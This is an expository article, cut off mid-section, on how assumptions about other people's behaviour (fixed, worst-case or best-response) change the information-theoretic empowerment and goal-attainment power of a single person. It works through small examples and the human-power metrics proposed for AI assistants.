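# What other people are assumed to do when computing one person's empowerment

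## What is a person's empowerment, and where do other people enter the calculation?

Empowerment measures how much a person, an animal or a machine can bring about by acting. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is expressed in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced it in research on artificial life. They wanted a drive that would serve any organism, whatever its body or later needs, and proposed that an organism benefits from staying where its actions have effects it can perceive. AI safety researchers have since taken up the idea. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, for example, use a related measure to design an AI system whose whole purpose is to preserve and spread human power.

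When a person is alone in a world, their empowerment can be calculated from how that world works. When other people also act in it, what the person's actions achieve depends on what the others do too. Anyone calculating the person's empowerment therefore has to assume that the others follow a given pattern of behaviour, work against the person as much as they can, or pursue their own interests. This choice can change the result from full control to none, even for the same person in the same room.

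### From actions to bits

Suppose Ann is alone with a dial that has four settings, and each setting lights a lamp of a different colour. Her policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each situation. There is only one situation here, so her policy is four probabilities, one for each setting.

Information theorists measure uncertainty about an outcome $O$ by its entropy, $H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$. Four equally likely colours have an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. The mutual information between Ann's action $A$ and the outcome is the part of this uncertainty that disappears for someone who learns what she did:

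$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A).$$

If Ann uses all four settings equally often, the mutual information is 2 bits, since the setting determines the colour and nothing remains uncertain. If she chooses red 70% of the time and each other colour 10% of the time, it drops to about 1.36 bits. The dial has not changed, only her habits. To get a number for what she *could* do, one takes the largest mutual information that any policy would achieve. This is the channel capacity:

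$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O).$$

For the dial, the capacity is 2 bits. More generally, a person who can reach any of $k$ distinguishable outcomes with certainty has a capacity of $\log_2 k$ bits, and the policy that achieves it makes all $k$ outcomes equally likely.

Unreliable equipment lowers the capacity. If a two-position switch controls a lamp that responds correctly nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, the capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the lamp responds correctly only half the time, the capacity is zero, because the switch position no longer affects the light.

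Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. The actions can be a sequence of $n$ steps, with the sensor reading taken at the end. Influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count, so an agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment. Computing the capacity involves a maximisation that treats the agent as free to follow any policy. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, stress that the policy achieving the maximum serves only to find out how much the agent could do, not to forecast its behaviour.

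*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second paper from 2005, calculates this for an agent on an infinite grid. The agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and it senses its own position. It can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for one step and $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits for five. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits near the box. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now also controls the box's position. If it can push the box but not see it, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

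### Two relatives built on goals

This definition doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a useless gadget with a thousand distinguishable settings gives its owner almost 10 bits of empowerment. Two other measures include goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER, in capitals, as the best expected reward a person can obtain, averaged over many reward functions they might have. A reward function $R$ gives each outcome a number, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the reward functions come. For a single decision,

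$$\text{POWER} = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_a \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,R(o)\Big].$$

For decisions that stretch over time, the general version of POWER uses the best attainable stream of rewards, leaves out the starting state's reward (which the agent cannot influence) and rescales the result to keep it finite. If each outcome's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a person stuck with one outcome has a POWER of 1/2, and a person who can choose between two has 2/3. POWER depends heavily on the reward distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Turner and colleagues note that if only a dead-end state carries any reward, that state has the highest POWER, so their results concern what holds for most distributions.

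Goal-attainment power is the measure that Heitzig and Potham use. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it (with a discount for delay, which a single decision does not need). Then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is larger than 1, which makes reliably attaining a goal worth more than a gamble. The value 2 is argued to be the natural choice. When $k$ goals can be attained with certainty, the result is $\log_2 k$ bits, which matches empowerment.

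The measures differ when chance is involved. For example, a machine might have two levers and four lamps, where lighting any given lamp is a possible goal. On the reliable version, the left lever always lights red and the right always lights green. On the coin-toss version, the left lever lights red or amber and the right lever lights green or blue, each with equal chance.

| Measure | Reliable levers | Coin-toss levers |
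|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| POWER (independent uniform rewards) | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Empowerment is the same on both machines because the colour always reveals which lever the person pulled. Goal-attainment power falls to zero, since four goals at probability 1/2 contribute $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$ to the sum, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The two measures also differ outside this example. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compared empowerment, goal-attainment power and a third quantity between them in simulated random environments. The scores were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

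### Where the other people come in

All the formulas so far contain $p(o \mid a)$, the probability of an outcome given one person's action. In a shared world, the outcome also depends on what other people do, so this probability is undefined until we specify how they act.

The simplest example is a two-button counter. Ann and Ben each have a button, and at the same moment each either presses it or does not. A display that both can see shows the number of presses.

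| Ann | Ben | Display |
|---|---|---|
| no press | no press | 0 |
| no press | press | 1 |
| press | no press | 1 |
| press | press | 2 |

When Ann presses, the display shows 1 or 2, depending on what Ben does. The table gives the probability of each display for each *pair* of actions, $p(o \mid a, b)$. Information theorists call such a device, with two senders and one receiver, a multiple-access channel. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, used channels of this type, including this counter, to study agents whose actions jointly affect a shared environment.

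To get from pairs back to Ann alone, one fills in Ben. Let $q(b)$ be the probability that Ben takes action $b$. Then

$$p_q(o \mid a) = \sum_b q(b)\; p(o \mid a, b),$$

and Ann's empowerment is the capacity of this averaged channel, which can be written $E(q)$ as a reminder that it is a function of Ben's behaviour. If there are several other people, $b$ stands for the whole list of their actions and $q$ for the joint probability of that list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same formula for a human and a robot, averaging out the robot's action under its policy before they compute the human's capacity.

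If Ben is idle and Ann knows it, then $q(\text{no press}) = 1$ and only two rows of the table remain. In one, Ann does not press and the display shows 0. In the other, she presses and it shows 1. She cannot make it show 2. Since she can reach either of the two outcomes with certainty, her empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. This is the easiest case, and any other behaviour of Ben's would put a different $q$ into the sum.

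The original definition allows for all this but doesn't state it. Klyubin and colleagues put everything outside the agent's own sensors and actuators into one variable, "the rest of the system", which presumably includes other agents. Their grid-world paper comes closest to the problem in a footnote about a predator, where they suggest treating all actions as having the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent, so that empowerment falls to zero. This gives the value of being caught, but the probability of being caught depends on how the predator moves, so calculating it requires a $q$.

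Other people can also be part of the outcome, like the pushable box. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, placed two agents on an eight-by-eight grid with wrapped edges and varied how much of the other's position each could sense. Empowerment rose with every bit of the other's position that the agents sensed when they could get in each other's way, but the extra sensing brought no such gain when they could not collide. The effect was tiny, with all values below about 0.016 bits. This is partly because the method pooled all starting positions, and on a wrapped grid an agent's final position reveals almost nothing about its last move unless you know where it started. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

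### Three ways to choose $q$

Once $q$ is in place the arithmetic is always the same. The three assumptions differ in where $q$ comes from.

- Under the fixed-policy assumption, $q$ is simply given: $q = q_0$. The others may be idle, act at random, follow habits or behave as some model predicts, but their policy does not react to the calculation. Ann's figure is $E(q_0)$.
- Under the worst-case assumption, the others do whatever most reduces her figure, which becomes $\min_q E(q)$. Nobody needs to know what Ben wants or usually does, only what he is able to do.
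- Under the best-response assumption, Ben has aims of his own. Let $u(a,b)$ be how much he likes the result of actions $a$ and $b$, and let $p(a)$ be Ann's policy. Then $q$ gives positive probability only to actions that maximise $\sum_a p(a)\,u(a,b)$. If Ann's policy is also a best response to his, the two policies form an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

The same substitution works for the goal-based measures. POWER becomes the best reward Ann can expect given $q$, averaged over reward functions, and each attainment probability $C_g$ becomes her chance of reaching $g$ given $q$.

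A 2021 post by Stavrianos, written under Alex Turner's mentorship, illustrates the range with a team project, where how well one member can do depends on how the teammates behave. The upper limit is a team that carries out the member's every wish, since that member then in effect chooses everybody's actions. The worst case is a team that sabotages the work, and the best-response case is a team whose members pursue their own ideas of a good result in equilibrium. The post then defines POWER for several players relative to a set of strategies that the analyst holds fixed, so the formula can be used for any of the three teams.

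Under the best-response assumption, Ben responds to Ann's *actual* policy, but computing her empowerment involves maximising over policies she might never follow. The usual solution is to find the equilibrium first, hold Ben's part of it fixed, and then calculate what Ann could do. The mismatch disappears if everyone is maximising their own empowerment, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026). Each agent in that model treats the others' actions as interference and picks the distribution of actions that maximises its own empowerment, until no agent can improve by changing alone. But when an agent decides what to do next, it assumes that all the others' actions are zero, which is a fixed policy of doing nothing. The paper therefore uses two of the assumptions at different stages of the computation.

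### Knowledge, order and chance

Naming one of the three assumptions still does not determine the empowerment figure. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has two switches, Ann's upstairs and Ben's downstairs. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so flipping either switch changes the light.

Suppose Ben sets his switch by tossing a fair coin. If Ann cannot see the result, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever she does, and her empowerment is zero. If she sees his switch before she touches hers, she can make the light come on or stay off at will, and she has 1 bit. Ben's policy is identical in both cases. The general rule, which Salge and colleagues state for any feature of the situation, is that knowing it never lowers average empowerment and may raise it:

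$$E(q) \;\le\; \sum_b q(b)\,E(b),$$

where $E(b)$ is Ann's empowerment when she knows that Ben takes action $b$. Which side of this inequality is appropriate depends on the facts. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that two agents acting in the same instant cannot know each other's moves, unless both have access to some common source of information that guides them.

The order of moves matters too. If Ben sets his switch after seeing Ann's, he can keep the lamp off whatever she does, so her empowerment is zero. His behaviour is then a response $q(b \mid a)$ to each of her actions rather than a single distribution $q(b)$, and the averaging formula has to change. If Ann goes last and can see his switch, she has 1 bit again, even against an opponent. Going last is not always better, though. In the comments under Stavrianos's post, Turner gives the example of Chicken, the game in which two drivers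 speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who credibly tears off the steering wheel has moved first, and the other driver now does best to swerve. An early commitment can therefore be a source of power against somebody who acts out of self-interest, but it only gives information to somebody determined to do harm.

Finally, worst-case empowerment can depend on whether the others can randomise. Suppose Ben wants to leave Ann with as little empowerment over the staircase lamp as possible. If he has to settle on one switch position that she knows in advance, she keeps her full 1 bit whichever position he chooses. If he can set the switch by tossing a coin out of her sight, she has 0 bits. Both this difference and the inequality above arise because $E(q)$ is a convex function of $q$, so mixing two behaviours never leaves Ann with more than the average of what she has under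 each, and may leave her with less than she has under either.

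## What does the figure mean if the others follow a fixed policy?

If we assume Ben follows a fixed policy, Ann's figure measures how much she could bring about while he follows it. Researchers have modelled him as idle, as acting at random, or as behaving the way someone predicts from his habits, the local norms or the goals he might have.

### The counter with an idle, a habitual and a random Ben

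In the two-button counter example, suppose Ann cannot see Ben's button when she decides whether to press her own. If she knows Ben is idle, her empowerment is still 1 bit.

Now let Ben toss a fair coin. If Ann does not press, the display shows 0 or 1 with equal chance, and if she presses, it shows 1 or 2 with equal chance. Suppose she presses half the time, which is her best policy here. The display then shows 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, an entropy of 1.5 bits. Once we know what Ann did, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, from Ben's coin. Her empowerment is the difference, 0.5 bits. The display reveals what she did when it reads 0 or 2, which happens half the time, but provides no information about it when it reads 1.

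For goal-attainment power, let the three displays be the possible goals and let $\zeta = 2$, so that we sum the squares of Ann's best chances of reaching each display. If Ben is idle, Ann can reach 0 or 1 for certain but can never reach 2, so the sum is $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ and the figure is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If Ben acts randomly, her best chance of reaching any given display is 1/2, so the sum is $3 \times (1/2)^2 = 0.75$ and the figure is $\log_2 0.75$, or about $-0.42$ bits.

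| Ben's policy, unseen by Ann | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power ($\zeta = 2$) | POWER (independent uniform rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Presses one time in ten | 0.77 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.64 |
| Presses half the time | 0.5 bits | −0.42 bits | 0.58 |
| Always presses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |

Ann's figures are the same whether Ben always presses or never does. If he always presses, she chooses between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. On this device, then, Ben's activity lowers her figures only when she can't predict it.

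### How a figure can be negative

Empowerment cannot be negative, because it is based on mutual information, but goal-attainment power can. It is the logarithm of an effective number of goals, and that number drops below one when chance decides most of what happens. A person with a single guaranteed outcome has zero bits of goal-attainment power. If the figure is negative, no outcome is guaranteed and the person can do little to change the odds.

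A person with a negative figure can still have influence. Suppose somebody disconnects Ann's button while Ben goes on tossing his coin. The display shows 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever Ann wants, so the sum is 1/2 and her figure is −1 bit. Reconnecting the button raises her figure to −0.42, a gain of about 0.58 bits. If Ben is idle, the same repair raises it from 0 bits to 1. The change an action makes to the figure is easier to interpret than the figure's sign.

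An inequality shows where the minus sign comes from. For a single decision by a fully rational person, with each outcome as a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is never less than

$$\max_{p(a)} \big[\, I(A;O) - (\zeta-1)\,H(O \mid A) \,\big].$$

The second term is the uncertainty that remains after the person acts. For Ann and a random Ben, the expression is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, a little below her −0.42. The 1 bit she loses comes entirely from Ben's coin flip.

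This is also the argument for setting $\zeta$ to 2. With $k$ outcomes, the highest figure is $\log_2 k$, for a person who can bring about any of them. The lowest is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, when every outcome has probability $1/k$ whatever the person does. At $\zeta = 2$ these extremes are equally far from zero, about 1.58 bits each way for the counter. Heitzig and Potham interpret the highest figure as the person being all-powerful, the lowest as "nature" being all-powerful, and zero as neither having any power, as when one outcome is bound to happen. In a shared world, much of this "nature" is other people. If Ann cannot tell what Ben will do, his actions count as chance in her figure, even if he has planned them carefully.

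Papers differ on whether the figure can be negative. The full 2026 version of the metric requires that every state of the world fulfils at least one possible goal. The present state then always contributes 1 to the sum, so the figure cannot be negative. In the counter, suppose we add the goal that the display is still blank, which is true before anyone acts. Ignoring the discount for delay, Ann's figures become $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ with an idle Ben and $\log_2 1.75 \approx 0.81$ with a random one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and count no goal as attained at the start, so the figure can fall without limit. If Ann's only possible goal were a display of 2 and Ben were idle, her figure would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

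### Idle others

An idle baseline takes the least computation, since there is no need to average over the others' possible actions. In the model of Shah and colleagues, agents use this baseline to choose their moves, whether they are trying to raise their own empowerment or a partner's. The model also calculates how strongly each action affects the future along the path the whole system would follow if nobody exerted any control.

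When the others are assumed to do nothing, the figure measures what a person could do if left alone in the world as it is. That is a fair description when the others are absent or asleep, or when the time step is too short for them to act. Otherwise the modeller has to decide what counts as doing nothing. A bird in a simulated flock that applies no control keeps flying. A driver who does nothing at motorway speed endangers everybody ahead, and a train driver who lets go of a dead man's handle stops the train. Doing nothing has specific effects on others in each case, so a modeller who defined the zero action differently would get a different figure.

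### Random others

A modeller who knows nothing about the others may prefer to give all their actions equal probability. Capdepuy and colleagues had another reason to use random movement in their 2007 experiments. It leaves the surroundings as unstructured as possible, whereas agents that follow rules tend to create clusters and empty areas that would show up in the results.

The first of these experiments placed two agents on an eight-by-eight grid and calculated empowerment from every possible starting position and every combination of the agents' moves, which amounts to giving the other agent's moves equal weight. In each step an agent could move one cell, unless the move would make the two bodies overlap. The bodies were L-shaped and came in ten sizes, and in an eleventh condition the agents could pass through each other. Each agent sensed its own position, which takes 6 bits on a grid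 of 64 cells, plus between 0 and 6 bits of the other's position. For each number of shared bits, the experimenters tried every way of hiding the rest and averaged the results. To add noise, they gave every sensor bit a 20% chance of being replaced by a random value.

As described above, sensing more of the other agent raised empowerment only if the two could collide. This is because collisions make the other's relative position after a move depend on the action taken. Suppose an agent tries to step right while the other stands still. Afterwards the other may be directly to its right, either because it blocked the step or because the agent moved next to it. It cannot be directly to the left, because the agent either just left that cell or was blocked by the other on its right. An agent that senses both positions can therefore infer something about its own action from the result. If the agents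 can pass through each other, every relative position is equally likely after every move, so it carries no information about the action. The benefit came from sensing the other agent along with the outcome. The experiment did not test whether knowing the other's position before moving helps, because it calculated the agent's capacity under one policy for all situations.

Larger bodies collide more often, and empowerment rose with body size up to a point. In further runs, it fell again when the agents were so large that they could hardly move. A similar pattern appeared in a second experiment, where single-cell agents moved at random on a larger grid and each sensed only how densely others surrounded it. Empowerment was highest at a medium density. With few agents around, an agent's moves could change little of what it sensed, and in a packed grid it could not move.

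A medium density was still best when the experimenters let an agent use a different policy for each sensor reading, but the exact best density then depended on the sensor's range. So even with everyone else's policy fixed at random, adding people around Ann could raise or lower her figure, depending on how many are already there and how much of them she perceives.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) also uses the random baseline, in a dungeon game where the player and an unscripted opponent take turns. The opponent scores each of its possible actions by adding half of its own expected empowerment, subtracting half of the player's, and adding a tenth of the influence that its actions have on what the player senses. It calculates all three quantities over three steps. The player's empowerment is calculated for the player's next turn. The other two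 are calculated for the opponent's own next turn, after the player has replied, and for these the opponent assumes that every possible reply is equally likely.

With this method, an opponent that could push the player shoved them off a platform into the surrounding lava and blocked the way back. When the designers also let the opponent heal the player, it healed them just enough to keep them alive and under its influence, but too weak to get out.

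Another scene on the same platform shows a problem with assuming that the player acts at random. An opponent that could fly escaped over the lava from a player who could only fight at close range. It planned as if the player were as likely to follow it into the lava as to stay on the platform, though no sensible player would follow. Guckelsberger and colleagues conclude that believable behaviour needs stronger assumptions about the player. They argue against assuming that the player tries to minimise the opponent's empowerment, since people often prefer to avoid a fight, and suggest assuming instead that the player tries to increase their own. They observed scenes but did not measure how different player models compare, so their evidence shows that the random model makes odd predictions but not how much replacing it would improve play.

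### Predicted others

An assistant meant to protect people's options has more reason to predict how they will behave. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an AI assistant learns to help a user while a bystander shares the environment. The user and the bystander both pursue goals, but as a deliberate simplification, neither responds strategically to the assistant. Real people may adapt after repeated disempowerment, but if a bystander loses power even in the simplest setting, the loss does not depend on strategic behaviour.

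*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) makes the most detailed use of predicted behaviour. Its metric is for a robot that shares a world with several people. The robot first works out how a person would act for each goal they might have, then calculates how often they would achieve that goal by acting this way.

For the first stage, the robot needs to know how good each action $a_h$ looks to person $h$ in pursuit of goal $g$:

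$$Q^m(s,g,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-h}\sim\mu_{-h}}\ \min_{a_r \in \mathcal{A}_r(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,U(s',g) + \gamma_h V^m(s',g)\,\big].$$

Here $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the next one. $U$ is 1 if the next state fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise, $V^m$ is the person's estimate of their later chances, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount for delay. The formula contains two assumptions about others. The term $\mu_{-h}$ stands for the person's fixed beliefs about what other people will do, which may reflect social norms. The minimum is a worst-case assumption about the robot. The person expects it to take the most damaging action in $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$, the set of actions it has not ruled out by an earlier commitment. Because the minimum is inside the average, the person assumes that the robot knows everyone else's action when it chooses its own.

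The person does not always take the best-looking action. With probability $\nu_h$ they act from habit, following a default policy $\pi^0_h$. Otherwise they choose better-looking actions more often than worse ones, to a degree set by a rationality parameter $\beta_h$:

$$\pi_h = \nu_h\,\pi^0_h + (1-\nu_h)\,\text{softmax}_{\beta_h}(Q^m).$$

In the second stage, the robot calculates $V^e(s,g)$, the probability that the person actually attains the goal, using its own expectations of how everyone will act instead of the person's beliefs. The person follows $\pi_h$, other people follow the policies that the robot has derived for them, averaged over their possible goals, and the robot follows its own planned policy instead of the worst case. These probabilities then replace the $C_g$ in the formula for goal-attainment power.

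One of the paper's examples shows why the two stages matter. A person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and can press one of two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, a fully rational person gets whichever task they want, and their power is 1 bit. Now suppose the robot secretly plans to react to the buttons in the same way but makes no commitment. The person assumes the worst reaction to either button, so both look equally useless and they pick one at random. They attain either goal half the time, and at $\zeta = 2$ their power is −1 bit. If the robot does A without asking, their power is 0. The robot's reactions are identical in the first two cases, so the 2-bit difference comes entirely from what the person can count on. The worst-case belief is there to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and Heitzig and Potham say it isn't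 meant to be realistic.

People's beliefs about each other can also be wrong under this metric. In another of the paper's examples, two people each have a single goal and either cooperate or defect. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the cooperator with probability 1/3. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. When each believes that the other will defect, cooperating looks better (1/3 against 1/6), so both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4 while expecting 1/3. The metric uses the 3/4, so it counts successes that people did not expect. If each learned that the other was cooperating, both would defect, because that is the best reply to a cooperator, and their chances would fall to 1/6.

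The same example helps to explain why Heitzig and Potham do not assume an equilibrium. It has two equilibria in which each person makes a definite choice, and in each of them one person defects and the other cooperates. The first person's chance of success is 1 in one equilibrium and 1/3 in the other, and the rules of the game do not determine which number to use. Fixed beliefs avoid this problem by letting the robot derive each person's behaviour separately before choosing its own policy. The robot also does not have to learn about people whose behaviour keeps changing in response to its learning.

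Fixing the other people's policies doesn't always make the solution unique. The paper's supplement gives an example of an imperfectly rational person who is alone and can keep returning to the same situation. How carefully this person chooses depends on how much they expect to gain, which depends on how carefully they will choose later. For one setting of the rationality parameter, the equations have three solutions, in which the person takes the better action about 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. The solution is unique if no situation can recur.

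### From beliefs to axioms

The August 2026 version of the metric assumes that no situation recurs. It takes as given a model of how each person behaves for each goal they might have, and no longer builds in a particular theory of how people think. The 2025 account of beliefs and habits appears in an appendix as one example of such a model. Heitzig and Potham then ask what form a measure of power must have to satisfy certain axioms.

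Six axioms concern the capability $C_g(s)$ to attain a single goal. The one that deals with other people requires that $C_g$ depend only on how likely each course of events is when the person pursues $g$, the robot follows its policy, and everybody else follows their predicted policies averaged over all their possible goals. The others say, for instance, that capability is zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that before the goal is attained it depends only on the capabilities the person may have one step later. The axioms leave some freedom, and Heitzig and Potham settle it with what they call a pragmatic choice of the simplest formula. Capability is 1 if the present state fulfils the goal and 0 if everything has ended without it. In all other states it is

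$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

which makes it a discounted probability of success.

Seven more axioms determine how to combine the capabilities into one figure, and here each requirement removes some of the possible formulas.

- Relabelling the goals makes no difference, any gain in capability raises power, and a goal on which two situations agree does not affect which of them ranks higher. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together these force power to be an increasing function of a sum $\sum_g f(C_g)$.
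- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. This preference for reliability makes $f$ curve upwards.
- Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher. Only $f(C) = C^{\zeta}$, up to a constant factor, satisfies this as well, and the upward curve means $\zeta > 1$.
- One person's figures for two unrelated situations add up, which turns the outer function into a logarithm.

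The result is $\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$. Unlike empowerment, it involves no maximum over Ann's policies. The model predicts her behavior too, so her mistakes lower her figure. If Ben is idle and Ann makes the wrong choice about pressing one time in ten, her sum is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$ and her figure is 0.70 bits. Her empowerment would still be 1 bit, provided the errors are in her choices and not in the button. Her figure is about the same if she makes no mistakes but Ben presses one time in ten.

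Averaging over another person's goals can give the same figure as assuming that person has none. In the counter example, suppose Ben is equally likely to want a display of 0, 1 or 2. If he wants 0 he does not press, if he wants 2 he presses, and if he wants 1 he may as well toss a coin, since he does not know what Ann will do. Averaged over the three goals, he presses half the time, so Ann's figure is −0.42 bits, the same as if Ben had no goals. If she knew his goal, she would have 1 bit in two of the three cases, and 0.53 bits on average. The average is the right input if Ann does not know what Ben wants, but it understates her power if she knows him well.

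### How far the figure can be trusted

The baseline can matter far more than it does in the counter. Suppose Ann's lamp works only while Ben's master switch is on. If Ben always leaves it on, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If he sets it by a coin toss that she cannot see, she has 0.32 bits, and if he always turns it off, she has none. A modeller who chooses the idle baseline, with the switch left on, gives Ann the same figure as someone whose lamp has no master switch, even though Ann can control hers only as long as Ben leaves his switch on.

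Random baselines can also err in the other direction, by understating a person's empowerment. Suppose a modeller knows that Ben either always presses or never does, but not which. Treating the two as equally likely gives Ann 0.5 bits, as in the counter's random row. But Ann has lived with Ben for years and knows which it is, so she has 1 bit either way. The lower figure comes from the modeller's ignorance. The modeller can correct it by calculating Ann's figure separately for each of Ben's possible policies and averaging the results, but this is right only if Ann knows what the modeller doesn't.

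Predicted policies are more realistic than either, but any mistake in the prediction carries over to the figure. If the model predicts that Ben presses one time in ten when he actually tosses a coin, Ann's goal-attainment power is computed as 0.70 bits when it is −0.42. Salge and colleagues note more generally that what an agent computes from its own model of the world approximates its empowerment, and that a poor model can skew the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their bounds apply to the real human only as far as the model of the human is accurate. Heitzig and Potham worry about a more systematic error, in which flaws in training could produce convenient but wrong models of human behaviour and lead to "wishful thinking". A partial check that relies less on prediction, proposed by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, is to compare how often users attain what they pursue, according to a deployed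 system's logs, with how often they would have attained it by chance.

The best defence of predicted policies is that planners need predictions. An engineer deciding where to put a pedestrian crossing wants to know where people can get to, given how drivers on that road actually drive. Assuming that the drivers are parked, or that they steer at random, would not help. This seems a good reason to prefer prediction to the other two baselines whenever there is evidence to base it on. But the defence depends on the predictions being accurate. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) states that, in planning generally, one can find the best policy for an agent given assumed policies for the others, but the result will not be the best for the system if the assumed policies differ from the true ones.

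The plan itself can cause such differences, since drivers may speed up or slow down once the crossing is there. The 2026 metric allows for some of this. Its model of people can include how they adapt to the robot's visible past actions, but not how they respond to its policy, which they cannot observe. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a model used for making decisions will sometimes influence the behaviour it predicts, and that they have not investigated how people affect one another's power.

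The third experiment of Capdepuy and colleagues shows what can happen when everyone acts on such figures. In it, 1,000 agents began by moving at random on a grid of 10,000 cells. After every million moves, the program recalculated empowerment from all the behaviour recorded, and the agents then moved towards whatever surroundings had the highest value. Each calculation treated the others' past behaviour as fixed, but its results changed how they behaved next. The agents formed dense clusters, some with a ring of other agents around them, and empowerment sometimes rose sharply as a structure took shape. None of these structures lasted, because the recalculated values eventually produced a new rule of movement and the agents rearranged themselves.

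## What is left of a person's power if the others do their worst?

Ann's worst-case empowerment is how much she can still bring about when Ben does everything he can to reduce it. If the list of his possible actions is complete, her actual empowerment can't be lower than this, whatever he wants.

"Whatever she can still bring about" has two possible meanings. Ann can *guarantee* an outcome if she has a single policy that brings it about no matter what Ben does. Ben *cannot prevent* an outcome if, for each thing he might do, Ann has a response that brings it about, even if she needs a different response each time. Everything Ann can guarantee is also something Ben cannot prevent, but the reverse is false. On the two-button counter, for example, Ben cannot prevent a display of 1, because Ann can press if he doesn't and leave her button alone if he does. But she cannot guarantee it without knowing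 what he did, because neither pressing nor refraining produces a 1 against both of his actions.

### The order of moves

Suppose first that neither can see the other's button. Let Ben press with probability $q$, and let $H(q)$ be the entropy of his choice. If Ann presses half the time, the mutual information between her action and the display is

$$I = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

If Ann tosses a coin to choose her press, she has at least 0.5 bits whatever policy Ben follows, provided he can't see her press. She has exactly 0.5 bits when Ben tosses a fair coin, and no other policy would then give her more. Ben's random policy from the previous section is therefore already the most damaging one he can follow without seeing her press.

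So with hidden simultaneous moves, the two meanings give the same number of bits. This holds for any device of the kind, not only the counter:

$$\max_{p}\min_{q} I(A;O) \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p} I(A;O).$$

On the left, Ann picks her policy first and Ben picks the most harmful reply. On the right, Ben goes first. Pereg and Steinberg (2017), in *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information at the Encoder*, give this equation as a classic result and note that it describes a game between a sender and a jammer. The equation means that neither side gains by knowing the other's *policy*, though either can gain by seeing the other's *action*. If Ben sees whether Ann has pressed, he can do the opposite every time, so the display always reads 1 and she has 0 bits. If Ann sees Ben's button before she acts, she has a full bit, because she can choose between two displays whatever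 he does.

### Why an opponent might toss a coin

The most harmful thing Ben can do with the staircase lamp, which is on only when its two switches differ, is to set his switch by a coin toss that Ann can't see. This takes away all her control. If Ben's switch is up with probability $q$, her empowerment is $1 - H(q)$, so even a switch that is up only one time in ten leaves her just 0.53 bits. Ann would have full control with his switch in either position if she knew which one it was in, so she loses control only because she can't tell.

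With the counter, Ben's coin toss reduces Ann's empowerment by half as much, because a display of 0 or 2 still shows what she did. If the counter also showed who had pressed, his coin toss would not reduce her empowerment at all. Randomising reduces it only to the extent that his actions can be mistaken for hers.

On other devices, tossing a coin is a poor form of sabotage. With the master switch from the previous section, Ben does more harm by keeping Ann's lamp off. A modeller who considers only fixed positions for Ben's switch would compute Ann's empowerment correctly for that lamp, but would overestimate it by one bit on the staircase.

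### An opponent who knows the goal

Empowerment does not refer to goals, so Ben needs only one plan to reduce it. With the two goal-based measures, the modeller also has to decide whether Ben knows Ann's goal.

If he doesn't know, he must pick one policy to use against all her possible goals, and a coin toss is again the most harmful. Her goal-attainment power is then −0.42 bits at $\zeta = 2$, as before. If he does know, he can tailor his behaviour to the goal:

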